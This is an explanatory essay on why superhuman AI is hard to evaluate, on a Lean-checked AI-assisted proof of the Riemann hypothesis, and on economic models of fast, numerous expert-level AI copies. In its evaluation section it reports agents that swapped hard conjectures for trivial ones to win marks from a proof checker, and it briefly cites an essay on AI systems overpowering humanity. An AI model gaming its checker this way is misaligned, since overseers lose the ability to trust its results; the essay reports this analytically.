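Elo ratings have no fixed maximum, so they could still register improvements in chess programs after 2006. A player earns a higher rating by beating the current best player, human or machine. AI Impacts knows of no particular upper bound on chess performance, although there may be one in practice. Draughts has a known limit because computer scientists solved it in 2007. A program can play it perfectly, and against a perfect opponent, no player can score better than another perfect player.

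Accuracy on a fixed set of questions can't exceed 100 per cent, and the useful limit is often lower. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, about 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong. A program that correctly recognises a mislabelled picture may lose a mark for it.

The developers of a model with an error rate of 3.3 per cent in 2016 examined its errors and found that only 43 per cent were genuine, or about 1.4 per cent of all the pictures. In the other cases, the label was wrong, the labelled object was hard to notice, or the model had given a reasonable alternative such as "monitor" for "desktop computer". Halving the genuine errors would improve the score by only 0.7 percentage points, and eliminating them would improve it by 1.4. A test like this can show that a system has reached the level of a trained person, but it can't distinguish a slightly better system from a vastly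 better one.

Human judges can reliably score performance only up to the limit of their own ability. Someone who knows the rules of Go can tell a beginner's move from a professional's, but not which of two professional moves is better. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised professional commentators, and some at first thought it was a mistake. The rules of Go determined the winner, but if the commentators' scores had done so, AlphaGo would have lost credit for one of its best moves.

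Genewein and colleagues call the general version of this difficulty "the evaluation problem". Developers need to know whether a change has made a system better, and automatic training needs a steady supply of scores. Once a system is above human level, developers can no longer compare its answers with human solutions, and people are too slow to review everything it produces. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows how to design a practical test of general superhuman intelligence, as opposed to performance on isolated tasks. Without one, progress might stall even if systems were capable of improving further.

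Progress could also go in the wrong direction. A large group of agents under pressure to score well may find a gap in an automatic checker and earn marks for behaviour that the checker's designers did not intend. The agents that replaced hard conjectures with trivial ones had found such a gap in their proof checker.

One possible remedy is to have machines produce the tests. Systems could compete against each other, as chess programs do, or one could set problems for another to solve. Contests have no ceiling, but they show only that the winner is better at beating its opponents, a skill that may be of little use elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues also propose measuring progress on an open-ended goal such as scientific discovery. This is closer to what people care about, but discoveries are rare, so the scores would be noisy and slow to arrive.

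### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematics avoids part of the evaluation problem, because a computer can check a proof that no person can follow. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write every step of a proof precisely enough for a short, trusted program to check it. The program doesn't need to be as capable as the person or machine that found the proof.

The most important test of this arrangement so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old question about prime numbers. Mathematicians study the primes using the zeta function. The hypothesis is that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. This is equivalent to saying that the number of primes up to any given size always stays close to a known estimate.

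On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written. It came without a paper that mathematicians could read.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers first checked that the proof's conclusion matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several independent checking programs then verified the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. The programs worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered. These precautions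 directly address the cheating that Genewein and colleagues describe.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis.

It is slightly less clear whether this was beyond every human. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript in which Alessandro Maria Masullo also tries to prove the hypothesis. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* that Masullo spent 12 years on it and used no AI. It was still unsettled then whether the manuscript was correct. If it is, an exceptional person with enough time could prove the hypothesis, and the main advantage of working with Claude was speed. Alpöge says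 the main argument began on 6 October, about six weeks before the announcement.

### Ideas, recombination and search

The proof followed a series of other results. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list AI's disproof in May 2026 of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of further solutions that OpenAI released in October. In theoretical computer science, Genewein and colleagues mention a Lean-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems.

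The contributions of people and machines varied a lot, even among results about the zeta function. In August 2026 Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but found a new result about the share of zeros that lie on the critical line. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and delegated the checking to 60 other copies of itself. The people involved did little more than encourage it to keep going.

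Persistence could explain much of this success. A mathematician who tested one idea a week would need twelve and a half years to test 650, and few people would continue for that long. A good number theorist might have had any one of the ideas. Anthropic made the fairly modest claim that the result extended mathematicians' ideas "in new and sometimes surprising ways".

The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that he saw no way for approaches of this kind to settle the full hypothesis. Even a proof that 100 per cent of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions, because there are infinitely many zeros. In the same sense, 100 per cent of whole numbers are not perfect squares, even though 4 and 9 are.

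Speed is an even more natural explanation for some results outside mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and others that found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. A skilled programmer could probably have done any small part of this work, but nobody could have done all of it that quickly.

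In October an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It states that the zeros of the zeta function stay at least some fixed distance from the edges of the strip where they can occur. Human experts unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One mathematician called its implications "staggering".

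Alpöge played a much larger part in the November proof than Anthropic's staff had in the August result. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together on a simpler problem, and he found the setting to try this in. Claude then took over much of the work. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

One of Claude's suggestions looks like a real idea. Mathematicians long ago proved a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. One of their methods, due to Sergei Stepanov, counts some points several times, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude proposed getting the same effect from a very long chain of theta lifts, an existing construction from another part of number theory. All the pieces were known, but Alpöge thought the suggestion would astonish other mathematicians.

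Outsiders disagree about how to describe the achievement. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador reports that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search against Kasparov. Zador, who is not a mathematician, used automatic analysis of the text and code of several proofs to map how widely they draw on different fields. But the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to explanations of the proof's "new ideas".

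The comparison with Deep Blue is only partly convincing, because Deep Blue could list every legal move, and nobody can list every promising idea in number theory. On 25 November Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a rewritten version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same theorems. A proof that worked by checking millions of separate cases would be hard to shorten so much, so this one probably contains an argument that people can learn.

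Zador reports that in March 2026 Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October Tao said that the hypothesis was still out of reach for AI, and guessed that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof arrived five weeks later. If Alpöge's description is right, the proof may well contain such a connection, so Tao could have been right about what the problem needed even though his date was wrong by more than two decades.

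Work by Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster on fluid equations more clearly extends other people's ideas. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a programme for showing that solutions can become infinite when a rough external force acts on the fluid. Alpöge and Buckmaster extended it to smooth forces, with extensive help from several language models.

### The abstraction barrier after the Riemann proof

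These results don't refute the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing are confined to human concepts. People had defined the zeta function, asked the question and built the checker, and theta lifts are also a human concept. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models' rapid success on benchmarks probably reflects mastery of knowledge that people have already defined and can verify. A defender of the hypothesis could say the same of the Riemann proof.

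But the results make the barrier less important as a limit on performance. Generations of mathematicians had most of the same concepts and did not find the proof. Even if a system can only recombine what people already know, it can evidently reach conclusions that very able people have long missed. Its performance is therefore not capped at expert level, at least in a subject where so much follows from a few definitions.

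Mathematicians may be able to test the barrier more directly as they study the proof. Finding new definitions in the code that turn out to be useful elsewhere would be good evidence that a model can form new concepts. If everything translates easily into existing terms, the proof won't count against the hypothesis. At the end of November it was too early to tell. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

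De Toffoli and Duede consider this lack of understanding a reason not to celebrate. They argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By this standard, the November files were not yet a proof, regardless of what the checkers found. The objection has some merit as a view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't change the comparison of abilities, because the files established a theorem that no published work had established before.

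"Empty" also seems too strong. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results are now established, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's 37th move and thinks that producing mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on proving things first and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proofs for them.

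### Weaknesses of the same generation of models

The Riemann proof was very badly written and needlessly long, and even the more readable version of the rewritten proof runs to 300,000 lines. The model was not the only cause. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge deliberately lengthened the written version because he found the big number funny. He later said that his figure of over 250,000 pages was a joke, and the real length was about 60,000 pages.

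Models have also had some trouble explaining the proof. Rubinstein has been using Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide for human readers. The 265-page version of 22 November reduces the main step to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The proof is enormous and that version took only two days, so later ones may be much better. Explaining the proof was clearly going to take longer than checking it, which took about a day.

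A superhuman result in one technical field is evidently a poor sign of expert-level performance in another. In the OpenAI and METR results, models of this generation still fail most complex coding tasks in inference and struggle to design useful AI evaluations. Most people who work on AI would find designing an evaluation much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can check whether the design is good. The lack of an automatic check is a weaker explanation for the coding failures, since programmers can usually test whether code works.

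## How much work expert-level systems could do through speed and copies

Many jobs have nothing like a proof checker, and in those jobs AI systems may spend years at or below the level of the best people. The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Holden Karnofsky have argued that machines of roughly human ability could still transform the world, because there could be so many of them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about machines that are both numerous and better than people.

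### Three pictures of a machine workforce

Hanson's machines are brain emulations, or "ems". In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines training one em for a job and copying it a million times. Hanson told Gizmodo that the original could be the person best suited to the work, so a typical em would be as capable as the very best humans. Like the copies of the bridge engineer, ems are at expert level because they are copied from experts.

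Hanson expects rapid growth because factories could make workers as well as machines. Today's factories can increase their output of machines fairly quickly, but raising and training the people who use them takes decades, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. With ems, the number of workers could grow along with the number of machines. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double at least once a month, compared with about once every 15 years now. After two years of monthly doubling, the economy would be about 17 million times larger (2^24), if nothing else ran short.

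The ems' speed follows from this growth rate. Hanson told the Future Thinkers podcast that ems would want to finish a career before their skills went out of date. Fitting a century of work into a month means thinking about 1,200 times faster than a human, and Hanson's round figure is 1,000. This argument concerns the speed that would suit the ems rather than the speed computers could deliver.

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, is about whether AI systems could overpower humanity if they cooperated to do so, but its estimate of their numbers applies to any kind of work. The argument doesn't depend on brain scans, and Karnofsky deliberately leaves out superintelligence. He assumes the systems have about the same abilities as people, perhaps comparable to well-paid scientists and software engineers.

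Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Using figures from a report by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036 and needs 10^30 operations (single additions or multiplications) to train and 10^14 a second to run. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 317 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more of themselves on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

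Amodei introduced the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated its definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Under this definition, the computers used to train an AI system could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based this range on the systems of 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. Each copy would also be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so the country of geniuses is superhuman in quality as well as in speed and number.

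This condition is easy to overlook. Amodei offers "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" as another name for the same kind of AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes a 2025 Anthropic submission to the US government that describes abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, so a system that only matched them would qualify. Amodei's 2026 essay imagines 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, but Fortune (2026) summarised this as the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

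Part of Amodei's argument would hold even if AI systems only matched the best human experts. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that increasing the number of talented researchers enough could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial immune mechanism. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. People eventually had this idea, so it didn't require superhuman intelligence, and a million expert-level biologists might have had it much sooner.

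| | Quality of each copy | Number | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Equal to the best humans | Perhaps trillions of copies of one person | About 1,000 times human |
| Karnofsky | Similar to skilled humans | Several hundred million at first | Human (implied) |
| Amodei | Better than Nobel Prize winners | Millions | 10 to 100 times human |

### Counting the copies

The number of copies that the training computers could run at once depends on four quantities:

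N = C / (T × f × s)

If training takes C operations and T seconds, the computers perform C / T operations a second. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of longer ones. A copy that uses f operations per token and produces s tokens a second needs f × s operations a second.

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), though Vladimir Nesov notes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest ones may have used more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 performs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, about two for each parameter it uses for that token.

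Suppose that training a model takes 10^26 operations over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), and that each copy of the model uses 2 × 10^11 operations per token and produces 100 tokens a second. The training computers then perform 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second and each copy uses 2 × 10^13, so the computers could run about 640,000 copies at once.

A model that used ten times as many parameters for each token would need ten times the computation, so the same computers could run only 64,000 copies. But larger models usually come from larger training runs. By a common rule of thumb, a developer with 100 times more computation makes the model ten times bigger and trains it on ten times more text. If training still took 90 days, the developer's computers could run 6.4 million copies of the bigger model, ten times the original number. Slowing each copy of the original model to 10 tokens a second would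 also allow 6.4 million copies, but would not increase the total work they do.

The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at running copies as at training a model. They are often less efficient, partly because a copy handling a very long text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. If the chips did only a quarter as much useful calculation, they could run about 160,000 copies.

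A leading company also has many more computers than it needs for one training run of this size. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 could perform about 10^25 operations a day, roughly nine times as many as the training computers in the example. That is enough to run nearly six million copies. Amodei's "millions of instances" is a reasonable estimate for a single company, though not yet for the computers behind an ordinary training run. The number of copies should rise quickly, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year.

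Karnofsky's assumptions give a much higher number, about 1.3 billion copies over 90 days. Each of his copies uses five times as many operations per second as a copy in the example, but his training run is 10,000 times larger.

### From copies to working days

A copy can do more or less work than a person, depending on how many tokens it needs for a job. Epoch AI assumes that people think at 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8 a second. A copy that produces 100 tokens a second is 12 times faster, near the bottom of Amodei's range. It also runs around the clock, so it does 36 human working days of work every 24 hours. By this measure, 640,000 copies are equivalent to 23 million people.

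However, models often write far more words to complete a task than a person would think while doing it. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a human an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a harder task, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model could complete the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

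| Basis of comparison | Tokens for one human working day | Workforce equivalent to 640,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 23 million |
| Software tasks, fewest tokens | 800,000 | 6.9 million |
| Software tasks, most tokens | 8 million | 690,000 |
| AISI's simulated attack | At least 12 million | At most 460,000 |

The same number of copies can therefore do the work of 23 million people or of fewer than half a million. The copies can also lose their speed advantage. A copy that wrote 30 million tokens one after another would need 83 hours, about four times as long as the human expert. That may be an overestimate, because token budgets often include text that the model only reads, which takes much less time.

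If future models need to reason for even longer, each copy will finish fewer tasks a day. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to use longer outputs well. In that case, developers would pay for the improvement again every time someone used the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Both could be right if new abilities are always expensive at first and then get cheaper.

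Other estimates also point to millions of workers. Epoch AI combined the thinking-speed and software-task comparisons and concluded that OpenAI's computers could run about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. These workers could do only the tasks that AI could already perform. Dividing the same computing power by the brain's estimated 10^15 operations a second gives only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI calls this gap 500-fold, but its own figures imply about 70.)

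01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated that the world had enough computing power for 6.8 million AI workers early that year. It assumed that each worker would produce 57.6 million output tokens a month, or 100 a second for 160 hours. The total is similar to Epoch AI's only by coincidence, since Epoch AI's estimate covers a single company. The range of Epoch AI's estimate is more informative than its midpoint, and even the bottom of that range is larger than the staff of most companies.

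### The falling cost of a copy

A copy producing 100 tokens a second costs $3.60 an hour at $10 per million output tokens, the price Epoch AI uses for GPT-5. A software engineer might cost $50 to $100 an hour. Based on the tokens models actually use, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 does an hour of an engineer's work for $1 to $10. AISI's simulated attack would cost about $300 at the same token price, or $15 for each hour of the expert's time.

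Prices have fallen since then. Fortune reported in September 2026 that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens, down from $1.15 in March. This average presumably includes a lot of cheap input tokens, so it doesn't mean that output from the best models costs 68 cents per million.

The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises a study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, which found that it has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The average price businesses paid fell at a rate of only about threefold a year between March and September. Customers who switch to each better model as soon as it comes out may never see their bills fall.

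Genewein and colleagues estimate, more cautiously, that the computing cost of running a fixed workload will fall at least fourfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware by a threefold yearly improvement in the efficiency of running models, then round down. At this rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. By then, almost anyone could afford a project on the scale of the AI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

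Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization", and it doesn't require the best systems to become more capable. A company that could afford one copy of an expert-level system today could afford about 1,000 in five years. They add that the increase may be smaller in practice, because useful work may require ever larger models, especially in fields such as computer security where attackers and defenders compete, and developers may use much of the new computing power for their own research.

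They also consider what cheap copies could do for research, which tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Human researchers take years to train, but a developer with an equally good artificial researcher could run 18 times as many copies within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing more.

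A developer unwilling to pay for more computers could wait for the copies to get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that an 18-fold increase would take a little over a year, because they expect effective computing power to grow tenfold a year. They acknowledge that the tenfold figure includes extra spending on hardware. With only the fourfold yearly fall in costs, the same increase would take about 25 months. Either period is very short compared with the half century over which the human workforce grew, although extra researchers don't make the experiments themselves run faster.

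Genewein and colleagues also imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today. They find it hard to argue that this would fall short of ASI, even if no single copy were better than a person, though the copies' shared blind spots might still limit them.

### High-volume work in 2026

AI systems already do a lot of work at roughly human quality. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic's engineers presumably have the skill to write most of this code themselves, so Claude's main contribution is volume.

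In a more striking case, AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. A programmer who translated 500 lines a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four years. The job required no new design, because the original program already specified what the new one had to do. That made it almost ideal for systems that were fast but no better than a good programmer.

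AI can write a large share of the code without greatly increasing output. If writing code takes up half of an engineer's time and AI does 80 per cent of it instantly, the engineer still has 60 per cent of the work left and becomes about 1.7 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering about 1.6 times as fast, close to the figure in this example, but sped up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2.

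AI has also begun to do more of the research itself. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which is a reason for caution, but measurement error is unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

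Outsiders have struggled to check how much difference this makes. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

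### Disputes over Karnofsky's numbers

Karnofsky's training run of 10^30 operations is easy to criticize because it would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing gets cheaper every year, which partly answers that criticism, but the systems of 2026 suggest that such a large run may not be needed. They can prove theorems that no person had proved, and most Claude models were trained with less than a ten-thousandth of that computation. If expert-level systems in other fields come from similar training runs, they will arrive sooner than Karnofsky assumed, but with far fewer copies at first.

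The amount of computation needed to run each copy is also uncertain. Karnofsky used a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and using the full estimate would cut the initial population from about 317 million to 32 million. Karnofsky replies that using all of the report's central estimates would strengthen the argument, because they also imply a larger training run at a later date. Current models support a low estimate. At the speed of human thought, a copy in the 640,000-copy example needs less than 2 × 10^12 operations a second, about a sixtieth of Karnofsky's figure, although this advantage disappears on tasks that require very long reasoning.

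Epoch AI concludes that 7 million digital workers would not cause explosive economic growth even if they could fully replace people, because the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger. But the leading AI companies employ perhaps 10,000 people between them, so 7 million digital workers assigned to AI research would outnumber their staff by 700 to one. Karnofsky's broader argument therefore doesn't depend on having hundreds of millions of copies at the start, as long as a smaller number can do research that makes copies cheaper.

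Some critics doubt that anyone could use so many workers at once. A company that suddenly gained a million employees would have to decide what each should do and keep them from duplicating or undoing one another's work. It would also have to turn many of their ideas into physical products, which need prototypes, trials and customers.

Copies of one model would be easier to organise than a million strangers, because they can start with the same knowledge and some of them can manage the others. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. They also say that researchers don't yet know how much groups of near-identical models can gain from working together. A company could probably find out gradually by adding copies over time, starting with work that divides easily, such as translating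 programs or searching for security flaws.

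## What limits fast and numerous expert-level systems

A million copies of an expert-level system may achieve far less than a million times what one copy does. They might have to wait for experiments, repeat one another's work, or run short of things that thinking can't supply, such as equipment or data. Simple formulas describe each of these limits and show when extra speed or copies would help.

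### Waiting for experiments

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a process. If a share w of the original time goes on steps that nobody can speed up, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 are spent thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. A system that thinks 100 times as fast does the thinking in 0.8 days but still waits 20 days for the experiments, so the project takes 20.8 days and is 4.8 times as fast. If the system thought a million times as fast as a human, the project would still take just over 20 days.

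Amodei's prediction that AI will deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up, looks demanding. If all the work formed a single chain of steps and thinking became 100 times faster, a tenfold speed-up would be possible only if waiting for experiments takes up no more than about 9 per cent of the time today. Biologists probably wait more than that, since Amodei says cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal experiments months and human studies years.

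Amodei argues that many of the most important discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would be at least a hundredfold speed-up, but a single year leaves almost no time to learn from a failed experiment and try again, however many other projects are going well.

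Faster thinking does little to shorten some delays, such as those in drug trials. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. Insilico used AI to find the drug, which is meant to treat lung scarring. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Finding the drug faster would not have shortened this stage, because doctors still have to recruit patients and see how their lungs change.

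More effective drugs might shorten clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and small benefits are hard to distinguish from chance. The number of patients a trial needs is generally inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so if a trial needs 1,000 patients to detect a certain benefit, it needs only 40 to detect one five times as large. By Amodei's count, regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

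Regulators need a fairly large trial to find rare side effects, however beneficial the drug is. An anti-ageing drug could take decades to test, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted its later effects.

### Repeating one another's work

Adding researchers usually brings less than a proportional increase in progress, because some of them duplicate what others are doing. Economists often describe this with an exponent, λ (lambda):

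effective effort = N^λ

In the term N^λ, N is the number of researchers working in parallel, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If λ is 1, a million copies make a million times as much progress as one. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1,000 times as much, and doubling their number raises progress by 41 per cent.

The value of λ matters a great deal at this scale. A million copies are equivalent to about 250,000 researchers if λ is 0.9, but only 63 if it is 0.3. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) includes λ in a model of AI research but leaves estimating it to future work. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets it to 1 in a model of the whole economy, which means no duplication.

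The value of λ probably also varies with the kind of work. It is close to 1 for searching a million medieval charters, since nobody needs to read the same charter twice, but it could be far lower for a problem that depends on a single idea. Even a good estimate from human research might not apply to copies of one model. The copies could share results immediately and agree to try different approaches, which would raise λ, but they would also tend to have the same ideas, which would lower it.

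Faster thinking avoids this penalty. If everything a research group does, including its meetings and wasted weeks, happened ten times faster, the group would duplicate just as much work but reach each result in a tenth of the time. The rate of progress is therefore proportional to speed, and a group of N copies running s times faster than people progresses at a rate of s × N^λ.

The table compares three ways to do a million researcher-days of thinking in one day, assuming that λ is 0.5.

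| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Progress compared with one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The smallest and fastest group does best, but only if it never has to wait. If it needs laboratory results, the time spent waiting for them almost immediately limits its overall speedup (Amdahl's law), whereas a large, slow group can run thousands of experiments at once. A developer who could choose would probably want a few very fast copies for mathematics and many slower ones for biology.

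### Running short of other inputs

Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots achieves little once every plane has one. Economists model such cases with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, L is cognitive labour and K is everything else, such as laboratories and machines. The number a sets how much weight K has. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below 1 the inputs are complements, like planes and pilots, and when it is above 1 they are substitutes, like gas and electric heating. (At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use K^a × L^(1 − a) instead.)

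Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1 and σ is 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2 / (1/K + 1/L). Ten times as much cognitive labour raises output from 1 to 1.82, and 100 times as much raises it to 1.98. As labour grows without limit, 1/L approaches zero and output approaches 2, double its starting level. The result is very different when the inputs are easier to substitute for each other.

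| σ | Output with 10 times the cognitive labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They treat production as a long list of essential tasks with a σ of 0.3, and call the scarcest tasks "weak links" because they hold back everything else. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of total costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

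(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP. With a σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider automating cognitive work worth a third of GDP. The same formula gives a gain of about 19 per cent (their draft has 18), which is small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. But the gain would be 50 per cent with a σ of 0.5, and GDP would more than triple with a σ of 0.75. The result depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure.

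In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

This explains well why ordinary computers changed less than their speed might suggest. It is less convincing as a forecast for expert-level AI, because a system that matched the best experts at all cognitive work could also decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Tonetti's list of jobs that people may keep for decades is more persuasive. It includes rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Most of these need hands or a human presence as well as thought.

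The same economists simulate what happens as machines gradually take over more tasks, including the tasks involved in finding new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been with constant growth. If the whole economy instead improves as the computer industry has, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In that case income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. (Nobody should take the infinity literally, but it shows how strongly the feedback works once the last weak links are gone.)

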